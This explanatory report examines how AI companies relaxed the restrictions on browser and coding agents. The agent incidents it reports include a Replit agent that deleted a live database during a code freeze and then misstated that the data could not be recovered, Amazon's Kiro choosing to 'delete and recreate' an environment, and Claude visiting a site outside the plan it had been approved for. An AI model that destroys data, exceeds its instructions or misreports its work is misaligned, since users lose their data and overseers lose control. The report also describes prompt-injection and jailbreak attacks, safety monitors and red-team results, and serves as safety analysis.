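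Watch Mode, which OpenAI carried over from Operator, turned on when the visual browser opened a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, and stayed on until the end of the task. It paused the agent whenever the user left, which gave her a chance to catch mistakes and prompt injections. OpenAI also lists Watch Mode as a defence against users who request harmful tasks, though those users would presumably be willing to watch. It may have made it harder for one person to run many abusive tasks at once. OpenAI describes Watch Mode only for the visual browser, so the agent could apparently keep reading a user's mail through a connector after she left.

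The agent asked the user to confirm actions that change something outside the conversation, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. These confirmations guarded against the agent's mistakes and gave the user a last chance to stop an attack. To protect passwords, the agent handed the browser to the user when a site required a login, and OpenAI took no screenshots while the user was in control.

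OpenAI released the agent first to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers. It extended access to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August, according to the product's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025). Enterprise administrators had to switch the agent on, and they could limit it to certain staff and ask OpenAI to block particular websites. But their compliance logs recorded only the conversations, not the agent's individual actions on its virtual computer, so a company investigating a leak might have seen what an employee asked for without seeing what the agent did.

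### How the restrictions changed

OpenAI said that it might revisit the limits on memory, the terminal and Watch Mode. It said the decision on Watch Mode would depend on its other safeguards and on what it learned from real use. OpenAI set no test that the agent had to pass before any of the three could be removed.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI relaxed any of these restrictions in ChatGPT agent itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for March to October 2026 record no change to the agent's memory or terminal rules. OpenAI later dropped the agent in favour of ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July 2026, and made the bigger changes in its newer products.

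| Restriction in July 2025 | Position by late 2026 | Published evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, have memory | None in the release notes |
| Terminal limited mainly to images and certain datasets | No change announced for the agent | Not applicable |
| Watch Mode on sensitive sites | ChatGPT Work's browser keeps running after the user leaves | New sign-in protections, but no test results |
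| Confirmation before consequential actions | Kept | Not applicable |

At first, ChatGPT Work was more restricted than its predecessor. Its "cloud browser" ran on a remote computer, and in July OpenAI told users to use only public websites that didn't require signing in or paying. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't get past the login. Another logged in to a site by hand and found that the agent then refused to control the page.

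OpenAI lifted this limit for Plus and Pro subscribers on 25 August, about seven weeks after Work's launch. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes several new protections. Users type their passwords into a secure form that the model can't see, and a second model checks each sign-in request for phishing. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. Users can instead let it approve addresses that look safe. They can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against this.

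Most of these measures protect the password or control where the agent goes. They offer less protection after the agent has signed in, when an attacker could try to misuse the account through an instruction planted on a permitted site. The session also stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Under Watch Mode, the agent stopped in a sensitive account if the user left, whereas OpenAI now advertises that a task can continue after the user has closed their computer. The main published safeguard at that point is the confirmation before a booking, a payment or another step that is hard to reverse.

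The change is defensible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents Work as an agent that can stay with a project for hours, and hardly anyone will watch a browser for that long. A person may consider one question about a payment more carefully than an hour of clicking. But a confirmation protects only against actions that the system recognises as consequential, and it may not recognise reading a page of private data as one. In its release note of 25 August, OpenAI cites no tests of signed-in browsing, and on the help page it says only that it tests for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions.

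Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September, go further. Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations, with permissions that the user sets. In an October release note about texting a dot, OpenAI mentions that the dot has the same memory and connected plugins over text as in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI avoided a similar combination in July 2025 by turning memory off. Better models and monitoring may well justify the change, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument in the release notes.

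On 14 September, OpenAI loosened the default for new connections to health data. ChatGPT can now use the data where relevant without asking each time, unless the user has chosen stricter settings or the action is sensitive, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's stated reason was that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen not to be asked repeatedly. That figure is good evidence of what people find convenient, but it doesn't measure how often the looser setting exposes data.

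Since June 2026, OpenAI has let anyone with an account turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits web access to reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection. While the agent was available, Lockdown Mode restricted it along with live browsing and deep research. Because the mode is optional, it mainly helps people who already know they are at risk.

### The precautionary "High" rating in biology

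OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. A model meets the biology threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its previous models were already close to the threshold and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating. The logic seems right to me, whatever one thinks of the evidence, because a company that compared each release only with the last might never find a change big enough to act on.

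The agent's tools contributed a lot to the improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version with its refusals removed and found that it performed about as well as o3 on tasks that needed little searching and better on tasks that needed more. On ten very hard questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong. Its virologists also found that they could combine background, experimental design and practical help in a single request more effectively than with earlier models.

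Other evidence left it uncertain how serious the threat was. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the unrestricted version and thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. They also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months, and judged that a beginner would still need laboratory skills.

The High rating activated several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. A fast classifier checked all the agent's traffic for biological content and passed anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which could block it. The two monitors covered tool calls as well as messages, so they could catch dangerous material that arrived through the browser. OpenAI also banned offending accounts, paid selected researchers to report jailbreaks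 and planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists.

On difficult prompts written by biologists, the trained model responded safely 87.9% of the time. The classifier caught 96% of biological content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in its own hard test set. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would get through all of them:

0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

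The true figure could be considerably higher, since the three numbers come from different test sets and a good jailbreak may get past more than one layer. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 40 hours attacking the agent, found three weaknesses that let it bypass some of the defences but not all. It warned that relying heavily on monitoring created a possible single point of failure. The caution also hindered legitimate users, because about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged in its test was harmless.

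To check whether the safeguarded product would help beginners, OpenAI gave people without a biology background two quizzes on making biological agents. Each person took one quiz with only ordinary search engines and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. Scores on the abrin quiz averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, while scores on the anthrax quiz averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and didn't find one. The abrin results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 15 percentage points, so the study is weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

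### How browsing contaminates capability tests

A browser makes it harder to measure what a model can do. If a test question and its answer are online, the agent can look up the answer and score well without the skill being tested. OpenAI calls this contamination. OpenAI had previously reported that an unrestricted version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, but the score fell after the company did more to remove contamination.

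Switching the browser off stops the agent from inflating its score by looking up test answers, but testers then assess a less capable system than the one customers will use. OpenAI largely did this in cybersecurity, where it focused on results without browsing and found the agent about as capable as o3. A real attacker could use the browser to read about a known flaw or find a published tool, and tests without browsing leave out that part of the danger.

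Using unpublished questions avoids much of the risk that a model will find the answers online. OpenAI had a private set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, so it could leave the browser on during the test. Browsing improved the scores somewhat. In a separate test of reproducing AI research papers, browsing made no visible difference, even though the papers' code was available on the web.

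The comparison system also needs the same tools as the agent. When OpenAI measured factual accuracy, it compared the agent with o3 with browsing enabled, because a comparison with o3 alone would have credited the new model with the browser's benefits. The agent did slightly worse, answering 91.4% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3. OpenAI found that some of the agent's "errors" came from more thorough research that exposed possible mistakes in the official answers.

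Testers also need the product to stay the same while they work. During part of SecureBio's assessment, the agent apparently stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3 on the affected questions, which probably reflects the changed configuration more than the agent OpenAI was preparing to release.

### What outside testers found after release

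Before the launch, government testers focused on the biological safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many harmful requests), and OpenAI patched them. Several cybersecurity organisations also tested the agent for prompt injection, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, had early access to ChatGPT agent and later tested the released version by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into.

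CAISI, which used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws, initially thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. But when it combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, the full attack worked about half the time. A test of the model's responses to planted instructions would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security test might have dismissed them as impossible to exploit. Confirmations might not have helped, since an attacker who controls the computer may not need the model to act.

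OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of CAISI's report. It doesn't say how long the released product had been vulnerable by then, or whether anyone else had found the same route. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the collaboration and says CAISI identified security issues in OpenAI's systems, but refers readers to OpenAI's post for the details.

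UK AISI continued working on the biological safeguards through the launch and into August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some concerned ways the product's configuration could let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker would have set off many warnings while developing a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's testers could continue despite these warnings because OpenAI had turned off account bans for them.

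The security company Aurascape reported a separate flaw in agent mode on 4 August 2025. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day and patched it within two weeks. It announced this in a press release that also promoted its own product for controlling agent mode, so its description of the danger deserves some caution.

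## Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 testers to general release

Anthropic took a year to bring Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to general release, whereas OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to three groups of subscribers at launch. Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google's Chrome browser that lets Claude read the open page, click, type, fill in forms and move between tabs. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic widened access from 1,000 testers to every paying subscriber, and its published attack success rates fell from 11.2% to between 0% and 0.3%. The product almost certainly became safer, but the figures can't show by how much because Anthropic changed the test during that period.

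Unlike ChatGPT agent, which ran on a remote computer, Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, where she is already signed in to her accounts. An attacker who hijacks the extension may be able to reach her email, her employer's systems and her cloud storage without logging in.

| Stage | Who had access | Main restrictions | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | No financial, adult or piracy sites; confirmation before high-risk actions | 11.2% attack success with new safeguards |
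| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | No change announced | 1.4% for Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker |
| Wider beta, December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers too | Administrators could allow or block sites | "Months of real-world testing", with no new rate |
| General release, August 2026 | All paid plans | No adult or piracy sites; permission needed for financial sites; most actions approved automatically | 0% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5 on a harder test |

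The December step probably reached the most new people, and Anthropic gave the least evidence for it.

### The pilot and the dispute over 11.2%

Anthropic recruited the testers from a waitlist of subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Testers could grant or withdraw access to individual sites. Claude asked them before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. In an experimental autonomous mode, Claude asked less often, but Anthropic kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

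Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all in autonomous mode. The new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer told staff to delete their messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards, Claude recognised the same email as probable phishing.

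Because of the choice of mode, the 11.2% gives no credit for users who read a confirmation and refuse it. It is also imprecise. If each of the 123 cases counted once, the margin of error would be nearly 6 percentage points either way, and larger if cases from the same scenario tended to succeed or fail together. (No whole number of cases out of 123 gives 11.2%, so Anthropic presumably ran some cases more than once, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the rate.)

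Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic had worked on defences against these attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop attacks it hadn't thought of.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had predicted that nobody could build a safe browser extension of this kind. He praised Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks and noted that the default settings kept users much more involved than autonomous mode did. But he didn't think it was reasonable to expect users to make good decisions about such risks. He had trouble imagining how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable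 protection.

Anthropic argued that its own tests couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears there. Attackers were also constantly inventing new methods, and other companies' browser agents were already emerging. A small group of trusted users would supply real examples for training the model and its defences. Anthropic accepted that the rate of successful attacks had to come "much closer to zero" before it widened access, but didn't name a figure.

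A pilot of this size was defensible, since the testers were volunteers and Anthropic had told them about the danger, although they couldn't consent for everyone whose emails were in their inboxes. Anthropic could expect to learn much less about attacks than about which sites people used, when they wanted Claude to ask before acting, and how often the defences interrupted legitimate work. If one user in a thousand met a real attack each month, the pilot would have produced about one example a month.

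Willison wanted protection that works every time, so his objection still applies at a rate of 1% or 0.3%. Anthropic's position was that some low rate would be acceptable, but it has never published that rate.

### The evidence for the beta

On 24 November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then, Anthropic had replaced the pilot's 123 test cases with an automated attacker that tried and combined many injection techniques already known to work. It gave the attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and measured what share of the attacks the model encountered succeeded.

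Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the four models tested. The attacks succeeded against it 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model and the least resistant with the improved safeguards, the rates were 12.0%, 11.1% and 2.4%. Each rate was based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so it was much less noisy than the pilot's. But there were 100 attempts per environment, so the attempts may have come from only a few dozen environments.

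The pilot's safeguards had halved attackers' success rate on Anthropic's original cases, but against the new attacker they cut Opus 4.5's rate by only a twentieth. Some of the difference may be due to the models. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the pilot's 11.2% showed how testers would have fared against a persistent attacker.

Anthropic said its progress on these tests had informed the decision to expand access. It also said that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that nobody had solved the problem. It didn't report how many attacks pilot users had faced or how many had succeeded, which is odd because it had justified the pilot as a way to learn what laboratory tests couldn't show.

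During the pilot, Anthropic also added scheduled tasks and the ability to work across several tabs. A scheduled task may run while nobody is watching, and working across tabs can make it easier for an instruction on one site to lead to an action on another. Anthropic didn't say whether its test covered either feature.

### Flaws reported after the December expansion

On 18 December, Anthropic extended the beta to its remaining paid plans. It also connected the extension to Claude Code, its coding agent, so developers could have Claude build a website and then check it for errors in the browser. *Claude in Chrome*, by researchers at the security company Zenity Labs, examines this version and objects to several design choices.

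Zenity Labs found that Claude always had the user's logins, with no setting to turn this off. Claude also had three tools meant for developers. One listed the requests a page made over the network, which Zenity Labs said could expose session identifiers and access tokens (codes that can let their holder into an account). Another read the technical messages that a page writes for its programmers. The third ran JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside whatever page was open. An attacker who hijacked Claude could use this third tool to run their own code on other people's sites, which browser makers have spent decades trying to prevent.

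Zenity Labs hadn't shown anyone stealing data this way, so this part of its analysis describes what an attacker might do after a successful injection. It did observe one failure in the "Ask before acting" mode, in which Claude drew up a plan, including the sites it expected to visit, and waited for approval. A researcher asked for a summary of a page and approved a simple plan, but Claude also opened Wikipedia, which wasn't in the plan.

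No attacker was involved and the visit did no harm. But a list of approved sites works as a safeguard only if Claude can't visit other sites. Zenity Labs concluded that the plan didn't strictly limit what Claude could do, and expected people to tire of approving plans and switch to the mode that didn't require approval.

### General release with fewer approvals

When Anthropic ended the beta in August 2026, it also stopped requiring users to approve every step. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) attributes this change to a classifier that checks each action before Claude takes it. Users can return to manual approval in the settings.

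Anthropic has also relaxed one of the pilot's site restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks permission before it opens a financial site, while adult and piracy sites remain off limits. Anthropic prohibits Claude from trading shares, bypassing captchas, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. Claude also asks before certain risky actions, such as downloading a file. The extension is off by default for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, and an administrator has to enable it and choose which sites it can use.

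The help page is hard to reconcile with the announcement. Anthropic promotes the extension as a way to reach internal dashboards, old business systems and vendor portals that have no connector, and lists drafting email replies as an example task. The help page strongly advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites containing other people's personal information. That describes most inboxes and many internal dashboards. Following this advice would leave a user with little use for the extension at work, but under Anthropic's terms, a user who ignored it would be responsible for whatever Claude did.

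Willison's worry about users' judgment therefore still applies in part. Users no longer have to approve every click, but they still have to decide which sites to trust and notice when Claude behaves strangely. The extension can also affect people who don't use it, because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and those can include their messages.

To support the release, Anthropic first reran the test it had developed around the time of the pilot. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, three of its 2026 models, even without the added safeguards. Anthropic retired the test because it couldn't distinguish between new models that all passed it.

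Anthropic then reported a harder test using attacks from professional red teamers. Without safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and described them all as low in severity, but it didn't publish a breakdown.

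### The same model on three tests

The apparent improvement from 11.2% to 1.4% to 0% reflects both better defences and changes in the test. Following a single model can separate the two. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 at least three times, with the safeguards it had when the beta began.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Opus 4.5 alone | With the safeguards of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
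| February 2026 | Automated attacker, 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Professional red teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The attack success rate with safeguards varied about eighty-fold, although the model was the same and, as far as Anthropic's descriptions show, so were the safeguards. In November the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they stopped only about a twentieth of the red teamers' otherwise successful attacks. The 1.4% success rate therefore greatly understated the risk that a skilled attacker posed to users in November 2025.

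The runs also differed in their use of extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Anthropic used it in August but not for the November figures or the February ones in the table. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because in February extended thinking raised the unprotected rate only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Anthropic's system cards cite research on adaptive attackers. This research implies that there is little evidence a published defence is effective until people who know how it works have tried hard to break it.

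Anthropic also changed how it judged whether an attack had succeeded. The AI model that graded the November test was no longer available in August. Anthropic switched to a more capable grading system and had people review the successful attacks, which produced fewer false alarms. Some of the November "successes" may therefore have been grading errors, and the new grader may account for part of the old test's fall to zero. In the 2026 system cards, a program inside the test environment checks whether the harmful action took place, which is more reliable when the action leaves a clear trace.

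The attack success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all the attacks planted or only those the agent saw. Suppose a tester plants instructions on 1,000 pages, and the agent reads 500 of them and obeys 50. The rate is 5% of attacks planted but 10% of attacks seen. Anthropic has generally used attacks seen, which better measures whether a model resists an instruction. But an agent also avoids an attack when it goes elsewhere before reaching the planted text, and this measure excludes those cases. In the August test, fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the other models, so its 17.6% rate somewhat overstates how often it would fail per attack planted.

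### The rates in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic introduced the harder test in May, in the system card for Opus 4.8, because that model had come close to zero on the previous one. The professional red teamers looked for attacks in more complex web environments. Anthropic selected 129 environments that it kept out of training, and each model faced ten attempts in each. The table gives results with extended thinking from the May card and from the July card for Opus 5.

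| Model and card | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 (May) | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% |
| Opus 4.7 (May) | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 (July) | 29.7% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% |
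| Sonnet 5 (July) | 0.9% | 7.0% | 0% |

With safeguards, 23.6% of attack attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded. The pilot had the same rate without safeguards, but the two figures aren't comparable because the attacks of May 2026 were far stronger. Safeguards that almost fully protected another model left Sonnet 4.6 badly exposed, five months after Anthropic had opened the extension to all paid plans.

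The two middle columns come from the same runs. An attacker who gets one try against Opus 4.8 succeeds about a third of the time, while one who can try ten versions succeeds in nearly two-thirds of the environments. If every attempt had the same independent 31.5% chance, ten attempts would succeed almost 98% of the time. The actual figure is much lower because attacks succeed repeatedly in some environments and never in others. Developers should publish both rates, because readers can't work out from the rate per attempt alone how much persistence helps an attacker.

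Newer and more capable models aren't always more resistant. Without protections, 5.9% of attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, in May, and 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5 in July. A developer that has approved a browser tool for one model should therefore test it again with the next, even if nothing else in the product has changed.

The red teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on other models. This makes Opus 4.7 look relatively weak, and means the test may have missed faults specific to Opus 4.8 and later models, as Anthropic acknowledges for Opus 4.8.

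The two rows for Opus 4.8 allow one of the few clean comparisons. Their unprotected results are identical, so the drop from 0.5% to 0.08% seems to come from the safeguards. In July, Anthropic used its strongest safeguards, which examine incoming content and screen the actions Claude is about to take. Even in this comparison the counts are tiny, since 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts.

Anthropic's help page gives a rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the July card's one in 1,290 (slightly under 0.08%). However, Anthropic says the figure comes from internal testing that combines known effective techniques, which sounds more like the automated attacker of November 2025 than the red teamers' attacks. Users can't tell which test the figure refers to, and the difference could be large. Anthropic adds that the risk is not zero and that new attacks may appear which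 its tests didn't cover.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether safeguards make up for a less resistant model, since they are a patch applied at deployment. This objection seems weak for the extension, because Anthropic runs the safeguards and users get them together with the model. It is stronger for browser agents that other companies build on the same models, which may not have equivalent protection.

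In May, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan held a one-week contest in which expert red teamers attacked Opus 4.8 and other models for prizes. Four of the twelve scenarios involved browsers. Anthropic was still setting up an equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published the July card. In a separate Gray Swan test of coding, computer use and other tools, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards had a 0.2% chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen attempts.

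The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) treated zero successful attacks in the browser test as a major result, while noting that it held only with the added safeguards. The result is impressive for a test this hard, but "solved" is too strong, because a model with a clean score on 129 environments could still fail many times in use.

### Zero successes and millions of users

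The calculation applied to ChatGPT agent's eight clean runs has a shortcut for larger tests. After n independent trials with no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.) With 1,290 attempts and no successes, the true rate for Opus 5 could be as high as 3/1,290, or 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment aren't independent, as the clustering shows. If each environment effectively counts as one trial, the bound is 3/129, or 2.3%. The right bound is probably between these two.

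The gap between Opus 5 at 0% and Fable 5 at 0.3% is also weak evidence of a real difference. If the August test had 1,290 attempts per model, 0.3% would be about four successes. If the two models were equally vulnerable, four independent successes would all fall on Fable 5 by chance one time in sixteen.

Small rates matter because of the number of people who use the product. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of users, times the attacks each one meets, times the attack success rate. With invented numbers, and one attack per user:

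1,000 users × 11.2% = 112 successes

5,000,000 users × 0.3% = 15,000 successes

The rate in the second line is about 37 times lower, but there are about 134 times as many victims. To keep the total at 112 with 5 million users, Anthropic would need a rate of roughly 0.002%, or one successful attack in about 45,000. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 134,000 independent attempts, all of them failing.

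These numbers don't predict real-world results. Most users may never meet a competent attack, and Anthropic points out that its test attackers can optimise against the exact scenario and aren't shut out after repeated failures, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But a product with 5 million users is a more attractive target than one with 1,000, so attacks per user may rise as the product becomes more popular.

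Real attacks are also unlikely to be independent. An attacker who finds wording that works can put it on a popular page and use it against every agent that reads the page. Anthropic might then see no successful attacks for months, followed by thousands in a day. The total harm would depend largely on how fast it noticed and blocked the attack.

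## Coding agents: from approving each action to standing permission

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, often with the same access to live systems as the developer. The company that develops it can make it more dangerous without adding a tool, by letting it ask for approval less often. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, so that a second AI model, instead of the user, screens risky actions by default. This is probably safer than how most people treated the approval prompts, but less safe than reviewing them carefully. Accidents at Replit and Amazon suggest that what an agent can access matters at least as much as how often it asks for approval.

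### What each level removes from human review

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, defines a permission mode as the setting for which actions Claude can take in a session without asking first. Coding agents in general offer some version of these levels:

| Level | What the agent does without asking | What the person no longer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads files | Which files it reads |
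| Ask each time | Reads files, then asks before most edits, commands and network requests | Which files it reads |
| Approve a plan | Carries out the steps of a plan she has accepted | Whether each command matches the plan |
| Edit freely | Reads and edits files | Each edit before the agent makes it |
| Act with automatic checks | Whatever a second model allows | Most individual actions |
| Act without checks | Almost everything | Every action, unless she happens to be watching |

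Claude Code's plan mode combines the first and third levels. Claude only reads files while it prepares a plan, and then presents the plan for approval. The user judges what Claude intends to do, which is easier than judging a string of commands, but she has to trust that the commands will follow the plan. (Zenity Labs saw Claude's browser extension visit a site outside an approved plan.)

Users change the mode through the interface or the settings. According to *Choose a permission mode*, telling Claude in the chat to stop asking does not change the mode. Users can also write rules for particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation for people building their own agents, a deny rule blocks a command even in the mode that skips all other checks. An allow rule gives standing permission, which can be much broader than it looks. For example, a user who is tired of approving Python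 programs might allow them all, but this permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

Replit sells an agent that builds apps from instructions in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with it when the agent deleted his live database. SaaStr says he lost 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

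The agent could reach the live data because Replit's apps at the time used one database for both testing and real customers. Lemkin hadn't realised this. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's product had no way to enforce one.

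The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he did. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false answer. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had panicked. That statement became the best-known part of the story, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

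Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He told users that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack. Within days Replit announced several changes:

- separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development one by default;
- a better system for restoring earlier versions, and access for the agent to the documentation about it;
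- a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code.

Separating the databases was the most important change because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Replit introduced it in a beta for new apps before extending it to everyone, so existing customers with live data had to wait. The planning mode is weaker protection because, although it lets users plan safely, it doesn't enforce a freeze once building resumes, as SaaStr points out.

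### Kiro: whose error was it?

Amazon launched its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025 and encouraged its engineers to use it. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked Kiro to a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed engineers letting Kiro make changes, when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

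Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

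In a statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

Amazon is right that the access was a human mistake and that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But that explains only why the deletion was possible. If the Financial Times' sources are correct, the agent also chose a drastic remedy that an experienced engineer might have avoided. An employer may give an engineer more access than she needs because it trusts her to judge when to use it, and an agent working under her account has the same access but not her judgment. Amazon didn't say whether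 anyone had approved the deletion. If someone had, the approval step failed too. If nobody had, the default that Amazon cites in Kiro's defence provided no protection at the time.

Amazon then required peer review for access to production systems (the ones customers use). This fits Amazon's account of the cause, and it would also help if the agent's judgment was at fault, because a second person has to review the access before any human or AI can use it.

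The two sides also disagreed about whether a second incident had affected AWS. Amazon called the claim that it had "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. One senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The argument resumed in March, when Amazon held a meeting about outages on its shopping site and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI. It also denied that junior engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026).

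The database in Nolan's headline belonged to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation treated the live site as safe to delete, and it deleted the site along with years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the data. Claude Code could have asked for his approval before each step, but he had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He later wrote that he had over-relied on it.

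### Why people stop reading the prompts

Grigorev's choice is common. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt when needed. This works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but is little use against a deletion that takes a second.

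*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, and that a product shouldn't treat it as a wish to approve the same thing in future. This matters for products that offer a "don't ask again" button when the user most wants the prompts to stop.

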